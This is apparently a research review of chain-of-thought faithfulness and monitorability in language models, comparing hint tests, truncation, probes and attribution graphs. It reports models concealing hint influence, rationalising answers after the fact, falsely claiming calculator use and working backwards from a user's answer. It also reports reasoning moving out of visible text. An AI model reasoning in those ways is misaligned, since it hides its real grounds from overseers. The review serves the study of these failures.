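In the hexadecimal problem, the model first multiplied five digits by four bits and got 20, which is wrong because the leading zero doesn't count. The most important sentence in the solution begins with "Alternatively" and proposes converting the number to decimal. The chance of reaching the right answer, 19, rose sharply after that sentence. The word "Alternatively" probably didn't cause the rise, because Bogdan and colleagues list five replacements for the sentence that don't contain the word, and two of them also led to the right answer. One of these two proposed the same conversion to decimal, and the other proposed converting the number step by step.

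The team also measured how much one sentence raises or lowers the probability of a later one. The examples below come from a solution that counts how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book.

| Sentence | Later sentence | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| A plan to count the 4s in the units place | "Starting with the 4's." | +0.39 |
| "So, the difference is 187 - 98 = 89." | "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." | +0.24 |
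| "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." | A decision to go through every step again | +0.32 |
| A total of all the 4s | A late check of the 4s in the hundreds place | −0.22 |

The "wait" sentence makes a check more likely, but the solution still ended with a wrong answer after the check. The model had counted 48 pages with a 4 in the units place, when there are 49, so the correct total is 188 4s. A passage that starts with "wait" can therefore look like a correction without correcting anything.

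The low scores for calculations should be interpreted with care. If the plan already determines a calculation, the model will redo it whenever researchers remove it, so the sentence will seem unimportant even though the answer depends on it. An older test, which stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, gives the opposite ranking: calculations shift the answer most. Planning sentences determine which calculations the model does, and those calculations supply the numbers. *Thought Branches* (2025) adds that models often restate a removed idea later in the text, so it proposes measuring importance only when the idea is absent from the entire solution.

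### Banning "wait" and steering towards it

Whereas resampling changes whole sentences, Qian and colleagues intervened on single words by setting the probability of words like "So" and "Wait" to zero. Accuracy on mathematics benchmarks fell significantly, while banning the same number of randomly chosen other words had little effect. Some of this difference may arise because a random word is likely to be one the model rarely uses. Banning "Wait" also prevents whatever usually follows it, so the experiment can't show whether the word itself improves accuracy or only comes before text that does.

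Steering vectors give a better idea of the order of events. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label the sentences in 500 solutions by three R1-distilled models. For each behaviour, they averaged the activations just before and during the sentences labelled with it, then subtracted the average over all the text. Adding the backtracking vector made the models abandon their current approach more often on 50 new tasks, and subtracting it made them do so less often. They scaled each vector to the length of an average activation, so the concern about oversized steering vectors applies here too.

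*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that the vector that best induced backtracking in an R1-distilled Llama model came from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence. Adding this vector made the model write "wait" and "hmm" more often, although it did not directly raise the score of "wait" or "but". This suggests that "wait" partly reflects a shift toward backtracking that began before the model wrote the word.

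The direction was also present in Llama-3.1-8B, the base model for the distilled one. Ward and colleagues ran the same solutions through the base model and computed a vector from its activations. This vector was similar to the distilled model's (cosine similarity 0.74) and caused just as much backtracking in the distilled model. Neither vector had this effect in the base model, so training on reasoning seems to have given an existing signal a new use. The direction is only one part of the mechanism. It was active in much of the text, whether or not the model was about to backtrack, and adding random noise also produced some extra "waits".

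These experiments concern changes in a model's line of reasoning, whereas "therefore" normally signals a deduction. Venhoff and colleagues also labelled deductions but did not try to steer them. They considered deduction fundamental to any language model and found that it made up a similar share of the text written by ordinary models and reasoning models. As a result, researchers know much more about the effects of "wait" than of "therefore".

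### Blocking attention to an earlier step

Researchers can test whether one step uses another by blocking the model's attention to the earlier step without changing the text. Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much the predictions for each later sentence changed. Unlike resampling, this mostly detects direct effects. The two methods agreed modestly, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

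In the hexadecimal problem, the model converts the number to decimal, later repeats the conversion, gets 419,430 again and writes "That seems correct." Blocking attention to the original result had an unusually strong effect on that sentence. The sentence contains no number to copy, so this is some evidence that the model compared the two results. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of the method, which is that blocking attention to a sentence puts the model in a state that never occurred in training.

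They also identified *receiver heads*, attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. These heads attended most to sentences expressing plans, doubts or checks, and least to calculations. Removing 512 receiver heads, over a quarter of the model's heads, lowered accuracy from 64% to 28%. Removing 512 other heads from the same layers lowered it to 37%. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but most of the drop comes from removing that many heads of any kind. A sentence's position in the solution also affects how much attention it receives.

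### Earlier results at the moment of use

*Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) comes closest to showing one written step drawing on another. In it, Ministral 3 8B Reasoning evaluated nested expressions such as "(True and False) or (True xor True)", where "xor" is the exclusive "or". The model wrote a line of logic and a result for each of an expression's 31 operations. It got 99% of the final answers right with these written steps but only 59% when it had to answer immediately, so it needed the steps to answer reliably.

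Chun and colleagues tracked how well a model's activations separated expressions in which a particular operation came out true from those in which it came out false. Their measure, *manifold capacity*, is 2/N, where N is the number of randomly chosen dimensions needed to separate the two groups with a flat boundary. It doesn't require a trained probe. In layer 20, capacity rose just before the model wrote an operation's result, then fell almost to its starting level. It rose again, less strongly, when a later operation required that result. Between these rises, a probe could still read the result with over 90% accuracy. Chun and colleagues suggest that the model keeps old results in its activations but makes them easily accessible only when a later operation requires them.

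The rise before a result is unsurprising, since the model is about to write "True" or "False". The later rise is more informative about derivation, and two findings count against simpler explanations of it. It remained when Chun and colleagues had the model write asterisks instead of repeating the earlier values in its line of logic ("True and True"), which suggests that the model was not just preparing to repeat them. The directions that separate A's values and B's values were also slightly opposed, which suggests that the activations carried both values separately. If the activations encoded only the new result, the directions should point roughly the same way, because "A and B" is true only if both parts are, so the result is correlated with each value.

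The main pattern also appeared in Qwen2.5-14B and gpt-oss-20b, and in a task where the model checked applicants' ages and incomes against eligibility rules in free prose. The values that a step depends on are thus accessible when the model computes that step, as expected if the model derives the step from them. But Chun and colleagues did not alter those values in the activations to see whether the result changed, so they have not shown that the model used them. The steps in their main task also followed a fixed layout without any "therefore".

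Good evidence suggests that models face real choices at some of the sentences where they plan or express doubt, and that these sentences change what follows. The evidence does not yet show that when a model writes "therefore", it has derived the conclusion from the sentence before. To test this in the hexadecimal example, researchers could edit the activations at that sentence to encode "between 2¹⁹ and 2²⁰", without changing the text. If the model then put the logarithm between 19 and 20, it must have used that sentence. If it still wrote 18 and 19, it may have gone back to 419,430 or settled on the conclusion earlier.

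## Testing stated reasoning from the outside

Researchers can test a model's stated reasoning without looking at its activations, by changing the prompt or the written steps and checking how the text and the answer change. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. These tests can't observe that computation, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, call what they measure behavioural faithfulness. A model fails the test if its text and answers are inconsistent, but a model that passes may still have reached its answers in a way its text doesn't describe.

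### Report and working memory

A written chain of reasoning can serve as a report of how the model reached its answer, as the model's working memory, or as both. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the chain to a scratchpad, where the model writes down an intermediate result and reads it back in.

The short proofs that Hong and colleagues studied mostly report reasoning that Gemma-2-9B had already done. They name the right rule and fact, both of which the model had found before it wrote the first word.

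For the opposite case, suppose a prompt asks which of four people took the last sandwich and adds that a professor suspects Bob. The model lists the clues against Bob and names him. If it would have named someone else without the list, it used the list as working memory. The list is still a misleading report of the model's reasoning, because it omits the professor's opinion, which determined which clues the model wrote down.

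### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the main test of the report in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, and found that these changed models' answers without appearing in the written reasoning. The current version has four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option.
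3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those chains acknowledge the hint.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models this way, using six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

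Other studies reported higher figures for DeepSeek-R1. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that it described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reported 74.8%. Young used more explicit hints than Chen and broader criteria for acknowledgement, and the model may have changed between the studies.

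Young tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 questions, again with six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference.

Those rates come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether each chain depended on the hint. A second method searched for keywords first and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models. It put the overall rate at 82.6%, 12.9 points higher. The two methods disagree most about hints that apply social pressure:

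| What the hint claims | Claude as judge | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the prompt contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

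The relative rankings change between the two methods in the published figures, although Young concludes that they are stable. The professor hint moves from second lowest to highest, and Qwen3.5-27B moves from seventh of the 12 models to first. A likely reason is that the keyword search counts any phrase like "the professor believes", even if the model then presents its answer as its own conclusion. A single percentage for "faithfulness" can refer either to mentioning a hint or to admitting to having followed it.

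Reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning and then a shorter answer for the user. Using keywords alone, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young calls this suppression, which may be too strong a word because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, and Young doesn't compare these figures with how often the models repeated other steps. Still, a reader who sees only the final answer will usually see no mention of the hint.

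### Contradictory answers without a hint

People rarely plant hints in real prompts, so Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary ones. They gave pairs of questions in which "yes" to one means "no" to the other to 15 instruction-tuned and reasoning models and, for comparison, one pretrained model. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and then whether the salt flat is south of the river.

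For the first question, the model reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. For the second, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and answered no again. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 99% of the time to the first and 63% of the time to the second. Each argument looks reasonable alone, but together they suggest that a preference for "no" influenced which argument the model gave.

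The team collected 4,834 such pairs and sampled ten answers to each question. They called a pair unfaithful if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors went in the direction the model favoured on similar questions.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
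| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a small thinking budget | 0.04% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore looks almost perfectly faithful here and mostly unfaithful in Chen's hint test. The percentages have different denominators. The hint test counts only cases where the hint changed the answer, while this test counts every pair, including those where the model knew the facts and had no reason to rationalise. This test also can't detect a rationalisation that supports the right answer both times.

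The lowest rates are also hard to interpret because Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of their pairs are still ambiguous. A few unclear questions could therefore account for both of Claude's unfaithful pairs. Ambiguity is a less plausible explanation for a rate of 13%.

A change of wording might also make a model recall different facts, in which case its stated reasoning could still accurately describe how it reached each answer. In about half of the unfaithful pairs (the median across models was 52%), the models changed the facts but not the type of argument, for example by giving a film two different release dates. In another 18%, they changed only the argument, which different recall can't explain.

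Arcuschin and colleagues also examined correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. One problem asks for which n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one set of numbers for n = 2 and found that they didn't satisfy the equation. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards, although its response contained no such examination.

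When the team asked the same model about that step in a new conversation, it judged the step invalid. This shows that the model can recognise the gap, but not that it did so while writing. Its claim of a careful examination is still inaccurate unless it did the work without writing it down, which seems unlikely for a proof about infinitely many cases. More likely, it guessed or recalled the answer.

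### Editing the chain

The second main design tests whether a model uses its chain of thought as working memory. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains short, inserted mistakes into them and paraphrased them, then checked whether the answer changed. The models depended on their chains much more in some tasks than in others. Paraphrasing did little harm, which suggests that the models were using the meaning of the steps rather than details of the wording.

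*LIFT* (2025) expresses the truncation test as a formula. For a question q, an answer a and written steps r₁ to rₙ, the importance of having step i and everything after it is:

sᵢ = log p(a | q, r₁, …, rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.90 after the full chain, 0.85 after two steps and 0.30 with no steps. Then s₃ is log(0.90/0.85), or about 0.06, and s₁ is log(0.90/0.30), or about 1.10. Nearly all of the chain's benefit comes from the first two steps.

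Inserting a mistake into a model's written reasoning tests whether the model follows the text even when it is wrong. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan et al., 2023) found that models changed their answers much more often after such edits if they had first split the question into smaller ones. The paper counts this as greater faithfulness. But the test gives the same score to a model that notices the mistake and corrects it as to one that ignores the written reasoning, because both keep their answers.

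A chain of reasoning can also be accurate when the answer stays the same after the chain is cut short. Gemma's proof would largely survive truncation, since the model had found the rule and the fact before it started writing. But the test would count the list of clues against Bob as working memory, even though the list omits the professor's influence.

### What an unmentioned hint shows

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests do not distinguish an unfaithful chain of thought from an incomplete one. A chain compresses a computation spread over many components into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out. They ran the hint test on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and at least 80% of the chains failed it in every setting.

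They then replaced each failed chain with three dots, leaving the hint in the prompt. If the answer changed, the chain had contributed to it. The answer changed for more than 20% of the failed chains in many settings, and for up to 60% in one of them. A separate test removes individual steps from the model's weights. For one model, at least half of the chains this test could assess passed it, so the same chain can fail one test of faithfulness and pass another.

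To find out how a hint reaches the answer, Zaman and Srivastava combined prompts and chains from different runs. These invented figures show the probability of the hinted answer in each combination:

| | Chain written without the hint | Chain written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Prompt with the hint | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Adding the hint to the prompt while keeping the original chain raises the probability by 0.20, which is the direct effect. Keeping the original prompt while swapping in the other chain raises it by 0.35, which is the indirect effect. The second chain carries much of the hint's influence even though it never mentions the hint.

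With the professor hint, the indirect effect was significantly above zero for all three models on all three question sets. The indirect effect was generally larger than the direct effect when black squares marked the hinted option, and smaller when tags in the prompt gave the answer outright. With those tags, Qwen3-32B's chains of thought made the hinted answer less likely.

The reasoning may account for less of the indirect effect than it appears to. Some chains already contain the answer, in a phrase such as "so the answer is B", which the model can copy. Repeating the test with the stated answer removed from each chain would show how much the remaining steps contribute.

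A further experiment measured how often at least one of many chains sampled for the same question acknowledged the hint. For a Gemma model and the professor hint, the chance was close to 90% with 16 chains. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise with more samples as a sign of incompleteness, but the chance would rise with more samples whatever the cause. If each chain had an independent 10% chance of acknowledging the hint, 16 chains would give 81%.

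Their main point is right, since a hint test can't show that the written steps had no effect on the answer. But the effects they measured concern working memory. Even if the list of clues did influence the verdict, someone who wants to know why the model accused Bob is no better informed. For that reader, leaving out the professor is a serious failure, whether the explanation is called unfaithful or incomplete.

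### Reasoning that models don't write down

How much a model depends on its written steps also changes as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models reason when they write no steps, and relates this to *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For n tokens with predicted probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is:

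perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining, the initial training on text, reason better without written steps. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. The trend is hard to avoid because pretraining aims to lower perplexity. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects further evidence of a strong correlation between low perplexity and reasoning without written steps.

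Some architectural changes have the same effect. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers more than once. That would let it do more sequential computation before it writes a token, easing the depth limit that makes written steps necessary for long deductions. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), Constantin reports that safety researchers believe the model does reason less in visible text. More generally, the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in its pre-release tests of models, several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

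If models keep improving at unwritten reasoning, truncating a chain of thought should change the answer less often, even on problems that once required written steps. The chains wouldn't necessarily become less accurate as reports of the model's reasoning, but editing them would provide less evidence of their accuracy, because a model that can reach the answer without its chain could answer correctly whether the chain was accurate or invented.

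## Testing stated reasoning against internal computation

Editing a prompt or a chain of thought shows how a model's answer changes, but not how the model computed it. Researchers who can read a model's activations can compare that computation with the stated reasoning more directly. A few detailed case studies have found both clear matches and clear mismatches. Larger studies are harder to interpret because nobody has an independent record of the computation to check their results against.

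### Attribution graphs of answers and explanations

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. For each prompt they drew an *attribution graph*, a map of the intermediate steps that lead to one output token:

1. They trained a substitute for the model's MLP blocks, built from 30 million features. Only a few are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept.
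2. They ran the prompt through the substitute, kept the original model's attention patterns, and added a correction wherever the substitute's output differed from the original's.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, and removed the weak links.
4. They grouped related features by hand, then suppressed each group in the original model to check the graph's predictions.

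For "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph links Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin, and also links Dallas directly to Austin. When the team replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude output "Sacramento", so it had used an intermediate fact that did not appear in its output.

The best-known mismatch between how a model computes an answer and how it explains it involves addition. Claude correctly gives 95 for 36 + 59, and the graph contains two parallel routes to that answer. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other looks up the last digit, which is 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

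The explanation is partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9. But the explanation describes carrying a 1 and adding the tens, while the graph instead shows a rough estimate of the whole sum. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to add by a separate process. Nothing in training forces the explanation to match the computation.

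An explanation written after the answer can also be accurate. Given a pregnant patient with abdominal pain and high blood pressure, Claude suggested asking about visual disturbances, then explained that the symptoms pointed to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were active before the word appeared. Suppressing them made Claude ask about decreased appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct disorder.

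### Steps followed, invented and worked backwards

Lindsey and colleagues also traced single steps in three chains of thought:

| Step required | What Claude writes | What the graph contains |
|---|---|---|
| √0.64 | the correct root | a calculation of the square root of 64 |
| cos(23423) | a value it says came from a calculator | no visible calculation |
| cos(23423), after the user suggests a final answer of 4 | 0.8, which it then multiplies by 5 | 4 divided by 5 |

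Claude had no calculator, so its claim to have used one is false whatever the graph contains. The conclusion that it guessed the value is less certain, because the method may have missed a calculation.

In the third chain, Claude worked backwards from the user's answer to a cosine that would produce it. The true cosine is about 0.76, so 0.8 alone could have come from a rough calculation. But when the team changed the suggested answer, the chain consistently ended at the new answer. With √0.64, Claude reached the correct result whatever the user suggested. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 and division also moved Claude's response away from 0.8.

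The short proofs discussed earlier also list their steps in a different order from the model's computation, but they still include the premises the model used. This chain instead presents a number derived from the user's answer as independent support for that answer.

These are the most direct comparisons of stated reasoning with internal computation in a commercial model, but they cover a handful of selected prompts. The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. It also takes the attention patterns as given, so the graph can't show why Claude attended to the user's answer.

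### Answers that probes can read early

A model can select the end of a text before it writes the words that lead there. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break before the second line, and altering them there changed the final word. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

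To test whether models settle on conclusions this way, researchers train probes to predict the final answer from activations early in the chain. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a simple version for yes-or-no questions. It takes the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:" and finds a direction from "no" answers to "yes" answers, in the same way as the truth direction described earlier. The probe then predicts the answer to a new question from how closely that question's activation lines up with this direction. The order of the options is random, so the probe can't succeed by detecting a preference for the letter A.

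Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tracked the answer through much longer chains from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance, so the team trained probes that take a weighted average over all the tokens so far. They compared these probes with two other ways of predicting the answer from an unfinished chain. One stops the model and makes it answer immediately. The other gives the text to a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which names an answer only if the text has indicated one.

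On MMLU-Redux, a set of general-knowledge questions, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The team summarised this as the average difference between the slopes of the probe's and the monitor's accuracy:

| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
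|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Boppana and colleagues call a chain *performative* when the model is already confident in an answer but keeps writing out reasoning without revealing that confidence. They conclude that chains on easy questions are often performative and that those on hard questions reflect genuine reasoning. The contrast is much sharper for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS. A slope difference near zero means only that the probe's and the monitor's accuracies rise at the same rate, so the probe could still be more accurate throughout. Since the monitor scores nothing until the text indicates an answer, some of the gap is the ordinary delay between working out an answer and stating it.

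### Whether the later steps are idle

Even when a probe can read the model's answer early in a chain of thought, the rest of the chain may still affect the final answer. Suppose a probe at the start of the chain predicts the final answer to 80 questions out of 100. In the other 20, the model may have changed its answer because of what it wrote. Even in the 80, the chain may have served as a check that would have corrected a wrong first answer.

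Boppana and colleagues found some support for this. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probe showed a large shift in the predicted answer, though they didn't consistently occur at the same point as the shift. Stopping the chain of thought once the probe's confidence was high saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Much of the later text was therefore unnecessary for a correct answer, but it may still have influenced the answer when present.

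In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe to predict whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. They then steered the model along the decision direction, which reversed its behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. After a reversal, the chain of thought often contained reasons for the new decision rather than objections to it.

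This shows that an early signal can shape both the decision and the text. It doesn't show that the signal affects the decision independently of the text, because the steered model may write reasons for calling a tool and then act on them. Researchers could test this by steering the model while supplying the reasoning it wrote without steering. If the decision still changed, the signal must have affected it without changing the written reasoning.

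Some decisions form late in the reasoning chain. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies a model that can abstain from acting, and uses probes to predict its decision at four points in the chain. Up to the three-quarter mark, the probes' AUROC was 0.64 to 0.68, not statistically better than the 0.631 achieved from the text alone, but it rose to 0.976 at the end of the chain.

The text baseline matters for early probes too. A request for today's weather makes a tool call likely, so a probe could predict the call by detecting the topic. By the end of the reasoning chain, the activations may contain a conclusion copied from the text, so a late probe could be detecting that copy.

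### Corrupting one step at a time

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked which steps affect the answer. They introduced an error into one step, deleted all the steps after it, and measured the change in the logit difference (LD) between the correct answer and its strongest competitor:

score = 100 × (LD_clean − LD_corrupted) / |LD_clean|

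For instance, if the logit difference falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. The team first divides each model's logit differences by a constant specific to that model, to make models comparable, but this constant cancels out of the score's formula.

The table shows the average scores on PrOntoQA's deduction problems and on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. It also gives the step at which corruption did the most damage.

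| Model | PrOntoQA score | Peak (of 16 steps) | GSM8K score | Peak (of 8 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6 | 16 | 96.7 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 84.3 | 16 | 96.1 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −52.5 | 11 | 61.5 | 6 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that influence peaks 70–85% of the way through a chain and then decays, but their figures don't show such a regular pattern. If we include a third task, on matching brackets, only three of the nine peaks fall in that range, and on PrOntoQA two of the three models peak at the last step. The team acknowledges that deleting the later steps also makes the result harder to interpret. A low score may mean that the model ignores the corrupted step, or that the steps before it were already enough.

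Gemma's negative score means that errors in the chain made it more confident of the right answer. A change of this size shows that the text influenced the answer, contrary to Ye and colleagues' interpretation that the chain is a rationalisation with no role in producing it. The wording of the errors may have contributed to the increase in confidence. In the team's example, "Every wumpus is a zumpus" becomes "No wumpus is a zumpus", and the added "no" could push a model towards "False" when that is the correct answer.

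### Reasoning steps without words

Some experimental models reason in vectors and write no intermediate steps. Coconut feeds its last-layer activation back in as the next input, without turning it into a word. CODI trains a single model to reason both in vectors and in written steps, and brings its activations during vector reasoning closer to those during written reasoning. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested versions of both, built on three models with up to 4 billion parameters and using six vector steps each.

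Replacing a single vector with zeros changed the answer to roughly 10–20% of arithmetic problems in several models, and more in some. On everyday-knowledge questions it mostly changed fewer than 10%. To trace influence between steps, the team altered step t and measured how far the model's predictions shifted when it had to answer from a later step s:

influence(t → s) = average KL(predictions before ‖ predictions after)

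In models trained to write their steps, each step mainly influenced the next one. In the vector models, influence often skipped steps, and in Coconut it tended to jump from an early step to the last. Influence may therefore pass through written steps in roughly the order they appear in the text, at least in small models trained on this format. However, the diagrams keep only the strongest outgoing link from each step, and zeroing a vector can put a model into a state it would never reach by itself.

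The team also recorded how soon the model could give the correct answer. Most of the solvable everyday-knowledge questions needed only a few steps, while arithmetic continued to benefit from more. But a question counted as solved if any step so far had produced the right answer. With five options per question, a model that guessed at random after each of the six steps would solve 74% of the questions by this measure. The early success on everyday questions may therefore partly reflect lucky guesses.

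A reasoning step that is a vector instead of text has no stated meaning, so researchers can't check whether it describes the model's computation accurately. They can still test whether it affects the answer.

### Controls for claims about self-explanation

When Claude explained its addition, it may have drawn on the computation that produced 95, or it may have made up a plausible explanation from the answer alone. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a standard of evidence for telling these apart. It covers explanations that a model gives after answering, not chains of thought.

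Eftekharizadeh added a sentence to 2,116 multiple-choice questions saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, this raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Asked why they had chosen it, the models mentioned the expert in only 0.4% to 6.4% of their explanations. The explanations might still depend on the expert's opinion without mentioning it, so Eftekharizadeh looked for internal evidence of three kinds and gave each its own control:

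| Evidence | Promising result | Control | Result with the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the effect | 2.4 times the effect of random components | Repeat the test on other questions | 1.85 times (2.0 required) |
| Patching activations from the answer into the explanation shifts it | 0.194 | Patch from a run where the expert names a different wrong option | 0.189 |
| A direction predicts the expert's choice, and removing it shifts the explanation | R² of 0.95 | Fit a direction to scrambled labels | 61–76% of the same shift |

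The patching result shows why the controls matter. The explanation shifted by almost the same amount whichever option the expert had named, so we can't tell from the shift whether the explanation used the expert's choice.

The result for the direction comes from Llama-3.2-3B, where removing it had the largest effect of its kind in the study, though only 0.28% of the effect of changing the expert's choice in the prompt. A random direction matched to the model's usual activations had a smaller effect, so a researcher using only that common control would have accepted the finding. Scrambling the labels is a stricter control because it repeats the whole fitting procedure without the information under test, much as control tasks do for probes.

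A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed on one measure, but the edits along the real direction were about 3 and 12 times as large as the edits along the two control directions, which could explain the pass. Also, when the expert names a different option, the expert stops agreeing with the answer the model has to explain, and the experiment can't separate these two changes. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the evidence neither establishes nor rules out that explanations use the expert's opinion.

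### Internal evidence and successful monitoring

Overseers want to know whether someone reading a chain of thought can catch a problem. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that this is a separate question from whether the chain reflects the model's computation. They present one case where monitoring failed even though they found internal evidence, and another where monitoring succeeded without such evidence.

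In the first case, DeepSeek-14B analysed 200 pieces of code for security flaws. Probes detected reasoning steps such as identifying a vulnerability with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.98. But the model was rereading its own text at the time, and classifiers that saw only the text did about as well. Stronger evidence comes from removing the probe's direction for identifying a vulnerability, which changed 15 of 59 verdicts, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions (p = 0.051). It also removed the identification step from 13 of the 27 reasoning chains that had contained one (p = 0.034).

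A jury of three OpenAI models then graded each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the chain, the answer and a reference solution. It matched the human grade for 42% of DeepSeek-14B's analyses, while always choosing "correct" would have matched 53%. The jury unanimously accepted a claim that embedded null characters would make a program write past the end of its memory, although the functions involved all stop at the same null character.

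The second case used hints that attributed a wrong answer to an expert, as in Eftekharizadeh's study. In all 22 test cases, a GPT-5.4 monitor correctly identified whether the hint had changed the answer. Seven activation-patching tests failed to find a small part of the model responsible for the change. The mechanism may be spread over many components, so this failure doesn't show that the chains were unfaithful.

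Both halves of the contrast are weaker than they appear. The jury had to judge whether the security analysis was correct, which is a different task from detecting what influenced it. The monitor with the perfect score didn't need the chain, because the final answer alone gave the same 22 correct results. The cases still support Li and colleagues' proposal that researchers state separately whether they have tested the link from computation to chain, from chain to answer, and from both to the monitor's verdict.

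### Detectors and the missing ground truth

A detector of unfaithful chains of thought has to learn from examples labelled faithful or unfaithful. Researchers can't look up the computation behind a chain, so these labels usually come from people who read the text. In FaithCoT-Bench, a common test set, expert annotators labelled chains from four models. The annotators agreed closely, which shows that they applied the same criteria to the text, but they could all be wrong about the computation.

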